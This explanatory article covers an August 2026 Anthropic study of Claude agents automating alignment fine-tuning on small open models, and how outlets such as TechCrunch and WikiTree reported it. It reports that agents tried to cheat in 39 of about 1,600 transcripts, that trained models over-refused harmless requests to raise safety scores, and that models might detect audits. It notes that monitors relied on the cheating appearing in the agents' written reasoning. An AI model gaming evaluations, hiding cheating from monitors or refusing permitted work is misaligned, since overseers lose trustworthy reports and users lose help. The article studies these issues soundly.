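# How the press reported Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers

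## What did the study do and find?

On 28 August 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, published a study in which Claude agents did AI safety research largely on their own. The agents devised and tested training methods that made much smaller AI models less prone to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and agreeing with users who are wrong. Chen Yueh-Han of the Anthropic Fellows Program, Jiaxin Wen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner of Anthropic wrote the paper. It came out of the Fellows Program, through which Anthropic funds and mentors researchers for some months of safety work.

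News outlets in several languages covered the study, and their headlines and openings emphasized quite different things. Some wrote about AI improving AI. That phrase recalls recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor, which can then do the same. Some saw a step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with competing definitions that loosely means AI matching people across most intellectual work. Others led with Claude beating human researchers, or with agents that cheat. To judge these descriptions, readers need to know which models the agents trained and what their scores measured.

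### The problem the agents worked on

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. An alignment failure is a kind of unwanted behaviour that this research tries to remove. Much of the practical work happens in post-training, the further training of an already trained model to change how it behaves. A developer picks an unwanted behaviour, builds examples of what the model should do instead, trains the model on them and measures the behaviour again. Developers usually measure behaviour with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule.

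Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose to automate this kind of work partly because the benchmarks already exist. An agent can use a benchmark score to check whether its fix helped, and it can repeat the cycle faster than a person. Chen and colleagues also considered the task comparatively safe to hand over, drawing on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026). Bowkis and colleagues worry about research that looks convincing but contains serious mistakes that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is aligned. They expect this mainly on tasks that are hard to supervise. With a benchmark chosen in advance, people don't have to judge each result, but this offers no protection if the benchmark measures the wrong thing.

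Anthropic had tried the approach once before, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Wen, Qiu and colleagues set agents to work on a single open problem, how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. Anthropic's announcement, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, describes nine agents running in parallel. After 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000, they had recovered 97% of the performance gap, where 100% would match a model trained on correct labels. The August study extends the approach to ten problems and to public benchmarks.

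### How a run works

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is a Claude agent that tries to improve a model, called the target model. It reads literature, proposes a training method, trains the target model with it and sees the score. For each alignment failure, Chen and colleagues ran five AARs in parallel, all using Claude Opus 4.8.

At the start of a run, four agents that use Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the web for earlier work on the failure and write up what they find in a shared survey. Each entry gives the training objective, settings and order of steps needed to repeat the method. The AARs can consult the survey throughout the run and add to it.

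Each AAR also receives a briefing that defines the failure, names the benchmarks, gives the target model's current score on each and sets out the rules. The briefing contains no test items. The AAR then looks at what the others have tried, searches the web again, ranks a few candidate methods and, before any training begins, writes a short paper on the top-ranked one. The paper includes a motivation, at least five references, a loss function (the quantity that training will minimise), a description of the data and the training settings. The system then freezes the text so that the AAR cannot later change its rationale to fit its results.

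A monitor, another copy of Opus 4.8, then reads the code and blocks it if it uses benchmark data, generates training data with a larger model, or copies behaviour from the AAR or any other frontier model. A separate monitor compares the code with the written proposal and rejects it if the two differ in substance. The ban on copying matters for interpreting the results because the easy way to make a small model behave more like Claude is to train it on Claude's answers, and that gain would reveal little about the quality of the agents' ideas.

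An approved method gets about 30 minutes of training on one H200, a data-centre graphics processor. A separate evaluator then loads the trained model, runs the tests and returns aggregate scores, so the AAR never sees a test question. The score and the code go to a forum and a leaderboard that all five AARs can read. Each AAR starts its next attempt in a fresh session, with only a memory file of what it has tried so far. The run ends after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores stop rising. Most runs produced between 150 and 220 proposals, while the one on reward hacking produced 44.

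The AARs may do better when they can read one another's results. In a trial on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues got a score of 23.3% with the full set-up and 17.1% without this sharing. But each score comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same condition differed by more than this gap, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

One example is the AARs' best method for reducing deception. The target model in this case, Google's Gemma-2-2B, correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked neutrally. But it may give a false answer if the user offers a tip for a more welcome one, or if the claim that the capital is Sydney appears in a passage it has to continue. The AAR collected the model's own answers to neutral questions and trained it to give the same answers under pressure. It also built pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement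 and the other a false one. The model had to affirm the true statement and correct the false one, which kept it from learning to contradict whatever the user adds. The training set had between 2,000 and 2,600 examples in total.

That recipe is fairly typical. Across all runs, 74% of the proposed methods used text that the target model had generated. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, was the main training method in 56% of proposals. Another 28% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The AARs mostly took known techniques and refined them over many attempts.

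### The ten failures and the models

All the target models in the main experiment are open, meaning that anyone can download and train them. They are also small, with between 2 and 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes otherwise | Qwen3.5-2B |
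| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that comes in a disguise, such as a role-play | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions that someone has hidden in a document or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage it does not need | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it otherwise treats as false | Gemma-2-2B |
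| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source in front of it does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people according to their demographic group | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal and neglects what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B |

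For each failure, the researchers considered only models that scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every relevant benchmark, where 1 is perfect, and chose the one with the most room to improve. This is a sensible way to test whether a method can work at all, since a model that already behaves well has nothing to fix. But the results describe small models with conspicuous problems. A current commercial model has already gone through extensive alignment training and would have a different starting point.

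### How the scoring works

The benchmarks differ in difficulty and in where each model starts, so raw scores would be hard to compare. The authors instead compute how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. For a single benchmark the formula is:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the target model's score before an AAR trains it, and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. On one hallucination benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B starts at 0.577, so a method that raises its score to about 0.79 closes half the gap to 1. A method that leaves the score unchanged closes none of the gap, and one that lowers it gets a negative share. The paper's term for this share is "headroom closed", while Anthropic calls it the percentage of the safety gap closed in its announcement.

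For each failure, the AARs try to improve results on three to five benchmarks, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the shares of the gap they close. If a method closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of the gap on three benchmarks, its score is the cube root of the product of those shares, or about 0.43. The ordinary average would be 0.50. The more uneven the shares are, the further the geometric mean falls below the ordinary average. Any benchmark that stays at or below its baseline counts as a zero, which makes the whole score zero, so an AAR gains nothing by doing very well on two benchmarks if it ignores a third.

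As a result, a low overall score can hide a large improvement on part of the problem. The best sycophancy method closed 67.7% of the gap on a benchmark about giving feedback and 33.3% on one built from personal dilemmas. Its overall score was about 26%, which implies that it closed less than a tenth of the gap on the remaining benchmark.

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when a team of AARs has only one benchmark to improve. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks that the team had not worked on, it closed 2.0% and minus 11.9% of the gap, meaning the model got worse on the second. They then repeated the test for jailbreaks with three teams, each working on a different benchmark. All three teams improved their own scores, but the average change on the other tests stayed within 0.03 of zero. An agent that optimises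 for a single test apparently learns to pass that test and little else, which seems reason enough to treat any single benchmark figure with suspicion.

### The main results

For each of the ten failures, the AARs found methods that raised the overall score, and the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap. The figures for the individual failures come from the August version of the paper, originally titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

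| Alignment failure | Safety gap closed | What was new in the held-out benchmark | Size of the larger test model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text adventures | 2 times |
| Deception | 82% | Different incentives to deceive | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | 79% | An agent that uses tools | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Another family of attacks | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, other occupations | 2 times |
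| Privacy violation | 57% | Another regulation, from a benchmark already in use | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | 41% | Other games, from a benchmark already in use | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Repeated pushback over several turns | 2 times |

The rows don't rank the failures by difficulty, because each failure has its own benchmarks and the ten failures are spread over five target models. The percentages are also a little high, because each comes from the best of many attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck. For deception, at least, luck doesn't explain much of the result, since Anthropic reports an average of 85% over several runs.

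The results on held-out benchmarks, which the AARs never saw, are more informative than these percentages. The authors used these benchmarks to find out whether a fix generalizes, and the system kept the data under a separate user account that only the evaluator could read. Each held-out benchmark had to test the same underlying mechanism as the other benchmarks but with new material. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard did better on the held-out test than the untrained model did. Some of these tests were more demanding than others. For prompt injection, the test moved from plain text to an agent working with tools, which is a real change of setting. For power seeking and privacy, it used a different portion of a benchmark that the AARs were already working on.

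The next test used Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool in which an AI auditor probes a model in simulated conversations and a judge scores the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. The auditor was told to invent a new scenario that might bring out the failure, and the conversations ran to one, three or five turns. The judge rated the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

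For each failure, Chen and colleagues took the leading methods and kept whichever scored highest on the held-out benchmark. They then ran Petri, which nobody had used to select methods. This makes Petri a more independent check than the benchmark, although one Claude model both ran the conversations and graded them.

Finally, the authors applied the chosen methods to larger models, running the same training recipe again on each one, and found that the gains persisted. In four cases the larger model also came from a different developer, which makes the result somewhat more impressive than the size ratio alone suggests. But the largest jump, 4.7 times, was from a model with 3 billion parameters to one with 14 billion, and both are small by the standards of 2026.

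### The week-long runs on bigger models

Fixing one failure could make another worse, and the main experiment's score would not show it. Chen and colleagues examined this in two further runs on the open models GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, which have 32 and 72 billion parameters. In each run, twelve AARs worked for a week with eight GPUs each, and Petri scored ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. Deception, sycophancy and concealed uncertainty were also scored in the main experiment, while the longer runs added others, including self-harm, sexual content and emotional reliance.

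The authors took the geometric mean over only the dimensions that improved and multiplied it by the fraction of the ten that did. A method that closes half the gap on one dimension and leaves the rest unchanged therefore scores a tenth of 50%, or 5%. A plain geometric mean would have worked badly because most of the ten scores were already near the safe end, and a single score that failed to move would have made the mean zero regardless of progress on the other nine.

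By this measure, the best acceptable method reached 21.6% on the 32-billion-parameter model and 38.7% on the 72-billion-parameter one. The average Petri score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger. There was little sign of the feared trade-off, in which reducing one failure worsens another. On the smaller model, 116 of 340 submissions improved all ten dimensions, and a rule against significant regressions was needed only twice.

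The study did find a different trade-off, between higher scores and willingness to answer harmless requests. The highest-scoring submission on the 32-billion model reached 48.0%, more than twice the eventual winner's score, but the system rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Excessive refusal was a factor in 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. A model that refuses more often looks safer on nearly every test of harm, so without a rule against excessive refusal, the AARs would have ended up using it to raise their scores. The authors acknowledge that some method might achieve the larger gain without the refusals, but a week of searching did not find one.

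### Why "mitigated" does not mean "fixed"

The paper's title uses the word "mitigate", and the Petri scores show that a stronger word would be wrong. Chen and colleagues give exact scores for two of the failures, based on 100 three-turn conversations with each model. The prompt injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, close to the safe end of the scale, but the deception score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. The trained model deceives less, but an auditor who sets out to make it lie still gets bad behaviour in a typical conversation.

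Under the formula used for the benchmarks, with 1 as the optimum, these scores mean that the prompt-injection method closes about 86% of the gap, in line with its 79% on the benchmarks. The deception method closes about 28%, against 82% on the benchmarks. The comparison is rough, since Petri counts the worst moment of a conversation and a benchmark averages over many items. Even so, closing "82% of the deception gap" does not mean that the model stopped deceiving people four times out of five.

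The authors also audited methods from lower on the leaderboard. On deception, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 under Petri, statistically indistinguishable from the winner's 5.7, so the winner's higher benchmark scores came with no visible improvement in the audit. A method near the bottom, which counted as a slight success on the benchmarks, scored 8.1, worse than the untrained model. The pattern was similar for prompt injection, where methods in the middle of the ranking already achieved most of the audit gain.

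Several explanations are possible. The models may have learned all they could from the benchmarks, or models this small may not improve much more after half an hour of training. Improvement may also continue too slowly for the test to detect. Chen and colleagues leave the question open, which is reasonable because they audited only four methods for each of two failures.

### What the capability check can detect

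Safety training can damage a model in other ways, and a useless model may still look safe. The study therefore includes a capability check, which rejects a method if the trained model gets clearly worse at knowledge questions, mathematics or following instructions. The check uses 300 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, 200 school-level word problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which contain instructions that a program can verify. An IFEval response counts as correct only if it follows every instruction in the prompt.

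Each score comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in a limited set of questions. A method fails only if the trained model scores "clearly" lower, meaning that its interval lies entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 prompts and a success rate of around 70%, an interval extends a little over 6 points in each direction, so two intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are nearly 13 points apart. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points, and methods that cause smaller losses pass.

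Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods. With five of them (prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination), the fall was between 9.5 and 12 points, slightly too small for the check to detect. A 12-point fall on 200 prompts means 24 more failures. MMLU scores stayed level or rose with eight of the ten methods, and GSM8K scores did so with seven, although GSM8K scores fell by 10 points with the reward-hacking method and by 5 with the social-bias method.

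No single drop proves much, but chance is unlikely to explain why all ten results moved in the same direction. The check is also lenient. A standard test of the difference between two scores, with the same number of prompts and the same success rate, would detect a fall of about 9 points, so some of the methods that passed might have failed under a stricter rule.

Instruction-following in particular may suffer because several of these fixes teach a model to disregard something in its input, such as a hidden command or pressure to lie. The model may then also disregard harmless requests, such as one to answer in three bullet points. The AAR that worked on deception foresaw this problem and added training examples to prevent it, but its method still had one of the five largest drops. The authors write that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

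### The limits that the authors state

Chen and colleagues confine their conclusions to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They do not expect the results to carry over automatically to open-ended research that has no reliable score, which is the kind that worries Bowkis and colleagues. The ten failures are also narrow compared with what can go wrong with a model in public use. Anthropic gives political bias as one example that the study left out. Some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, so an AAR would have nothing to optimise against.

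The study used benchmarks and simulated conversations as proxies for a model's behaviour with real users, which it did not measure. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which presents three case studies from the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact, describes the same difficulty in other attempts to automate alignment work, observing that the metrics agents optimise often fail to capture the purpose of the task. The single-benchmark experiments on prompt injection and jailbreaks clearly show this problem. Using several benchmarks and a held-out one reduces it, though some of it seems to remain, judging by the deception audits.

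The study also did not test whether the improvements last. Developers commonly put a model through extensive reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Doing this after applying one of the fixes might weaken or undo the fix. The capability check covered only three abilities, so a method could have harmed others, such as writing or programming, without anyone noticing.

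Slow experiments would also limit this approach. An AAR could try well over a hundred methods because each took half an hour to train and the tests ran quickly. Some failures may show up only when a model works as an agent for days, and measuring those reliably would take many long runs. Chen and colleagues think alignment work on such failures would continue but might advance more slowly than work on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

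Besides the main experiment, the paper includes a comparison with ideas from 28 human researchers, a search of the agents' records for cheating, and a trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 made training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 (a version of the model saved during training).

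## How did news outlets report it?

Headlines drew more on these smaller experiments than on the main one. In *앤트로픽 클로드, 인간 안전연구자 28명 제치고 시간당 4달러로 성과 냈다*, Song Tae-seop (2026) reported on the South Korean news site WikiTree that Claude had beaten 28 human safety researchers. The New Stack, a site about software development, mentioned both Claude's success and its cheating. The news aggregator Four Signals listed the New Stack article as *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026). The American technology site TechCrunch focused on self-improving AI.

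The table sorts the three headlines by frame, meaning the aspect of the story that comes first.

| Outlet | Date in 2026 | Headline | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCrunch | 28 or 29 August | "An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI" | AI improving AI |
| WikiTree | 30 August | "Anthropic's Claude beats 28 human safety researchers, gets results at $4 an hour" (translated) | Claude beating human researchers |
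| The New Stack | By 31 August | "Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures", followed by "Then it tried to cheat 2.4% of the time" | Success, then cheating |

None of the three headlines mentions AGI. WikiTree's keywords for its article include "recursive self-improvement" and "automated AI research", but not AGI. Song's closest reference to AGI in the account of the results is a prediction, credited to TechCrunch, that human AI researchers could soon become useless.

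### Two headlines in English

TechCrunch's headline doesn't indicate that the study was about safety. Someone who read only the headline might also assume that Claude had been improving itself, but in the main experiment it trained small models from other developers. The word "peek" is fairly modest, though, and leaves open how much self-improvement the study showed.

TechCrunch called the result a step toward recursive self-improvement. Song relays the reasoning that a model able to improve its own alignment training might go on to improve training in general, and that human AI researchers might then soon have nothing left to do. This argument generalizes from problems that have benchmarks to all of AI development, which is a much larger step than anything in the main experiment. Anthropic had encouraged the association with recursive self-improvement by opening its announcement with a reference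 to AI beginning to build itself.

The New Stack's headline is more specific and easier to misread. "Fixed" is too strong, because the model trained against deception still behaved badly in the Petri audits. "All 10 alignment failures" sounds like a complete list, and since the headline mentions no other model, readers could easily think the failures were Claude's own rather than those of the models it was training.

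The word "then" also puts the cheating after the repairs, but the attempts came during the research itself. Song reports that a monitor reviewed about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39. The 2.4% is therefore a share of transcripts, so "2.4% of the time" is loose. "Tried" is fair, because the count includes attempts whether or not they succeeded.

### WikiTree's article

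WikiTree ran the story in its economy section, which suits the emphasis on cost. Song opens with the claim that AI can improve its own safety without human researchers, which is broader than the headline and closer to TechCrunch's frame. In the study, however, people chose the ten failures, the benchmarks and the models, and wrote the rules the agents worked under.

Song's opening paragraph gives the paper's August title in full, including the word "mitigate", and then says that Claude improved on all ten benchmarks. The study covered ten failures, each with several benchmarks, as Song correctly reports two paragraphs later.

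Most of the article describes the research in some detail, including the agents' research cycle, the ban on copying Claude's behaviour and the monitor that enforced it. Song even names the three benchmarks for privacy violations, the same example Anthropic used in its announcement.

The figures come from several places, and Song usually identifies them.

| Figure | What it refers to | Source that Song credits |
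|---|---|---|
| 28 people, up to 8 hours each | The human comparison group | Anthropic |
| 20% | How much better Claude's best deception method did than the best human proposal | Anthropic |
| 6 hours | Average time for the best automated researcher to overtake the human methods | The paper, as TechCrunch quoted it |
| $4 and $150 an hour | The cost of running an automated researcher, and the pay of a human one | The paper |
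| 4.7 times | Size of the largest follow-up model relative to the model first trained | None given |
| 98% | Share of sycophancy proposals that relied on one published technique | None given |
| 60 hours, over 50 solutions | Claude Sonnet 5's work on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 | None given |
| 15,000 times | Efficiency compared with Anthropic's production alignment process | Anthropic |
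| 39 of about 1,600 | Transcripts with attempts to cheat | Anthropic |

Song's account of the results includes these numbers but not the size of the main effect. Song explains the measure, the share of the safety gap closed, but reports no value for any of the ten failures. Readers learn that Claude made progress on all ten and beat the human proposals, but not how widely the gains varied from one failure to another. Song also mentions a model 4.7 times larger without saying there that the starting model had 3 billion parameters. The increase sounds less impressive with that detail than if readers imagine starting from a commercial system.

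Song also overstates how well the models kept their abilities. He writes in the opening paragraph, and again in the results, that Claude made the improvements without reducing them. Anthropic's summary likewise describes fixes that worked "without degrading capabilities". In the current version of the paper, Chen and colleagues write more cautiously that general capability is "largely" preserved. Even that overstates the result for instruction-following, which got worse with all ten reported methods.

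### The headline and its qualification

Song's headline presents a contest between Claude and 28 people. Song reports in the fifth paragraph that Anthropic did not read the result that way because the human participants had no chance to refine the methods they submitted. Anthropic instead treated the comparison as support for a workflow in which Claude finds promising methods and people develop them further.

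The headline and sub-headline both say that Claude beat the researchers, with no hint that the conditions were unequal. The qualification is not especially well hidden, since it appears in the fifth of at least eleven paragraphs, but many people will have read only the headline and sub-headline.

Song then compares the announcement with the paper and describes the paper as more categorical, citing two passages that TechCrunch had quoted from it. The first is about automated researchers overtaking experienced people within six hours on average, and the second is that research directions from humans did not improve performance. Chen and colleagues still make the second point in the current version, adding that today's agents "may not need guidance from experienced researchers". The contest in WikiTree's headline therefore has some basis in the paper, even if Anthropic discourages that framing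 in its announcement.

The headline gives only the $4 hourly price, but Song specifies in the body that this pays for API inference, the charge for running Claude. The graphics processors used for training are a separate expense. Five agents working for a full 48 hours at $4 an hour each would cost $960, not counting the hardware.

In the sub-headline, the same $4 comes right after the news that a weaker model had aligned a stronger one, as if it were the cost of that experiment, but in the body of the article it is part of the comparison with human researchers.

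### The weaker model and the stronger one

The other experiment in the sub-headline is the trial with Claude Sonnet 5. Song introduces it with Anthropic's question of whether developers could leave the alignment of more powerful successors to Claude if it becomes better than people at alignment research. Sonnet 5 ranks below Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general model ability. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of the usual alignment training.

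According to Song, Sonnet 5 had brought the checkpoint's alignment scores close to the production model's after 60 hours. Its final solution used about 2,000 training examples, made from simple templates or public datasets. The article then gives a claimed 15,000-fold gain in efficiency, without explaining whether that compares data, money or time.

The August trial, in which one Claude model helped to train another, is the part of the story closest to AI improving AI. It would have supported that frame better than the main experiment, but WikiTree gave it only the second line of the sub-headline. The trial is also easy to confuse with Anthropic's earlier study, which Song mentions as the predecessor. In that study, Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, whereas in the August trial the weaker model did the research itself.

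After describing the trial, Song reports that the agents mostly refined known techniques, which makes them look less inventive. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a method already in the literature. Claude's contribution was to produce those answers with activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal representations while it generates text, instead of the usual prompting. This gave it cleaner training examples.

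That is a good description of what the agents were doing, but it fits poorly with the prediction about obsolete researchers in the next paragraph. An agent that refines published techniques still depends, at least for now, on someone having published them. Song doesn't reconcile the description with the prediction.

### Where the cheating appears

The New Stack put cheating in its headline, while WikiTree's article doesn't discuss it until the eleventh paragraph, under a final heading that says Claude cheats too and introduces monitoring and limits. Song reports that Anthropic had recently learned that Claude could cheat by extracting test answers from a remote API and picking among its results. Anthropic therefore had Claude Opus 4.8 check the agents' transcripts for such behaviour.

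Along with the 39 cases, Song reports Anthropic's cautious optimism that the monitoring had caught most of the cheating. Anthropic is optimistic because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. This matters because a monitor of this kind has much less evidence if a model cheats without writing about it. The New Stack's figure depends on the same tendency, since it counts what Opus 4.8 found in the records of agents that also ran on Opus 4.8.

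Neither placement is obviously wrong. A general report could reasonably mention the cheating late, because it affected a small share of the transcripts. But the cheating also affects whether the scores can be trusted, and someone who stopped reading WikiTree's article after the comparison with humans would not know that this question had come up.

### Who relied on whom

Song worked from TechCrunch and Anthropic's announcement, and credits both throughout. TechCrunch supplied the quotations from the paper and the article's boldest prediction, that the study is a step toward recursive self-improvement. Anthropic, whose product was being tested, supplied the main qualifications (the warning about the human comparison and the discussion of cheating) and most of the experimental detail.

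TechCrunch and WikiTree do not independently confirm each other, since one borrowed from the other and both described the same paper. Four Signals also added no reporting of its own when it listed The New Stack's article on 31 August with a one-line description about alignment failures and cheating.

Some of this coverage was partly automated. Four Signals uses an AI persona to score articles for their relevance to engineering managers, and it gave this one 7.7 overall, with 9 for novelty and 5 for how easily readers could act on it. Unite.AI, which covers AI, published its report under the byline of an AI-generated analyst. WikiTree's article has a human byline, but its illustrations are AI-generated, according to their captions.

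In describing the results, Song cites no researcher from outside Anthropic, directly or through TechCrunch. The only person named there is Chen, as the study's leader, and the quotations are from the paper. The article appeared at 2:26 a.m. on a Sunday in Korea, less than two days after Anthropic's announcement, which left little time to find someone to comment.

An outside specialist could have pointed out fairly basic details, such as how small the trained models were or how much loss of ability the capability check allowed. Both were in the paper, but a reporter working quickly from an announcement and another outlet's article would have had to know to look for them.

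## Did the study show AI improving AI?

The phrase "self-improving AI" in TechCrunch's headline could mean that an AI trains some other AI, that it improves a model of its own family (as when one Claude model makes another better behaved), or that it builds a successor more capable than itself, which then builds the next one, and so on. Most of the hopes and fears about self-improvement concern the last of these. The August study has plenty of evidence on AI training other AI, and one short experiment on Claude improving Claude. It included no attempt to have an AI build a more capable successor.

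### Training other developers' models

All the target models in the main experiment came from outside Anthropic: Alibaba's Qwen, Microsoft's Phi, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo. Claude agents trained these models, and the models' safety scores rose, so in the plainest sense an AI did improve other AIs. How impressive this is depends on how much of the work people left to the agents.

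Chen and colleagues made many decisions before any agent started. They chose ten widely studied failures that a model in public use could plausibly show. They checked each candidate benchmark by hand, reading about 25 test items and 25 model responses before including it. They also picked the target models, wrote the rules and set the limits on time and hardware. Each agent's briefing included a one-line hint on how to do better on each benchmark. For one hallucination benchmark, the hint was to answer using only what the passage states. Describing the desired behaviour is much easier than finding a way to train it, but each agent started with a well-defined problem.

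From there the agents chose the methods and built the data without people, and even the monitors were Claude models. Chen and colleagues envisage people then refining the most promising methods, but the study stops before that step and does not test the handover.

The people who chose the tests and rules decided what counted as an improvement, and this mattered a lot in the week-long runs on GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Chen and colleagues foresaw several ways a model could get a better Petri score without becoming safer, and wrote a rule against each. For example, a model that produces gibberish looks harmless because it gives the judge nothing to object to, and one that recognises an audit may behave well only while the audit lasts. The system therefore rejected models that had become less coherent or more aware of being tested, along with those that refused too much.

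On the 72-billion-parameter model, the four highest raw scores ranged from 43 to 54, above the best acceptable score of 38.7. All four came from models that had begun to refuse harmless requests and had got worse at school-level arithmetic. People had written the rules that excluded these scores, and those rules determined which method won.

On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best acceptable score reached 11.2 within two hours, 17.1 by the end of the first day and 21.6 on the last day. On the larger model, it rose from 4.2 after two hours to 38.7 by the third day, but 112 more submissions over the remaining 80 hours did not improve it. Both runs used a lot of computing power, about 16,000 GPU-hours each.

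One would expect a researcher of fixed ability working on a fixed problem to make fast progress early and then level off. Self-improvement in the strong sense should look different, because the researcher would also be getting better. In these runs, every agent used the same Opus 4.8 model on the seventh day as on the first, and had only gained a longer record of what had already failed.

The gains were also uneven, so even "safer" is only a rough description of the 32-billion-parameter model. The winning method on that model closed 54% of the gap on sexual content, but only 12% on misinformation and 9% on harmful uplift (giving people real help with harmful acts).

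People usually take an "improved" AI to be a more capable one. The agents had a different goal, and the capability check was only meant to limit damage to other abilities. Instruction-following got worse. This matters because a self-improvement loop speeds up when models get better at research, and a model that has stopped flattering its users isn't obviously better at research.

Many of the fixes also relied on abilities the target model already had. The Gemma model, for instance, could already give the true answers that its training taught it to stick to. Such training makes behaviour more consistent but adds little knowledge or skill. Reinforcement learning is better suited to building new skills, but the AARs rarely proposed it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the limit of half an hour on one GPU.

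### Claude improving Claude

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour at once in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. They consider this arrangement more relevant to the future than the main experiment, in which the AI researcher was far stronger than the models it trained. A company that wants an AI to align its next and best model will have only weaker models to do the work.

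Sonnet 5 worked under somewhat different rules from the AARs in the main experiment. Petri replaced the public benchmarks because frontier models already work as agents whose behavioural failures could do direct harm. The system rejected any solution that made one of the ten failures significantly worse, or that made the checkpoint more aware of being tested or more inclined to refuse harmless requests. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not propose new training methods, which kept each attempt cheap and fast.

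In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's starting score and a perfect one. The released Opus 4.8, which has had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72% of the same gap. By this measure, Sonnet 5 achieved about nine tenths of the production process's improvement, but its version still has 35% of the gap to close, a quarter more than the released model's 28%.

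This is a strong result for two and a half days of work, but some of the gain could be specific to the Petri audit. Unlike the AARs in the main experiment, Sonnet 5 worked directly to raise the Petri score, and the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts. Chen and colleagues report no separate held-out test for this trial, although Petri's open-ended conversations are harder to overfit than a fixed set of questions.

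The checkpoint had also been through initial supervised training that included alignment-relevant data, and the trial can't separate the effect of that earlier data from the effect of Sonnet 5's examples.

Another experiment in the paper gives some reason to think that the Opus checkpoint, where Sonnet 5 could change only the training data, was unusually easy to improve. Better data alone did little for a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters. AARs working on sycophancy in that model closed only 4.5% of the gap when they could build any data they liked but had to use ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They closed 18.7% when Chen and colleagues also allowed self-distillation, which trains a model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, and 26.4% when there were no restrictions.

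The comparison is rough, because the Qwen figures come from single runs on one failure and use a different score. Still, a large model that has already had some alignment training may respond to a few thousand examples in a way that a small one can't. If so, part of the 65% is due to Opus 4.8 itself and to the people who had already trained it.

### How much weaker was the weaker model?

The two models in this trial were close in capability. Chen and colleagues give Sonnet 5 a score of 156 and the Opus 4.8 checkpoint 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Song, however, presented the trial as a weak model successfully aligning a strong one in the sub-headline of his WikiTree article.

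A two-point difference is small given how uncertain these scores are. In the data for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores about 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Some of that uncertainty probably affects all models alike, so the ranking may well be right even if the individual scores are off. The 158 also appears to be the score of the released Opus 4.8, and a checkpoint that lacked much of the later training may have been less capable.

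On its product page for Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the model's performance as close to that of Opus 4.8 at a lower price. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May, and its *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 is dated 30 June. The "successor" in this trial, Opus 4.8, therefore came out a month before the model it was supposed to succeed. Anthropic judged that neither model advanced the company's capability frontier when it was released.

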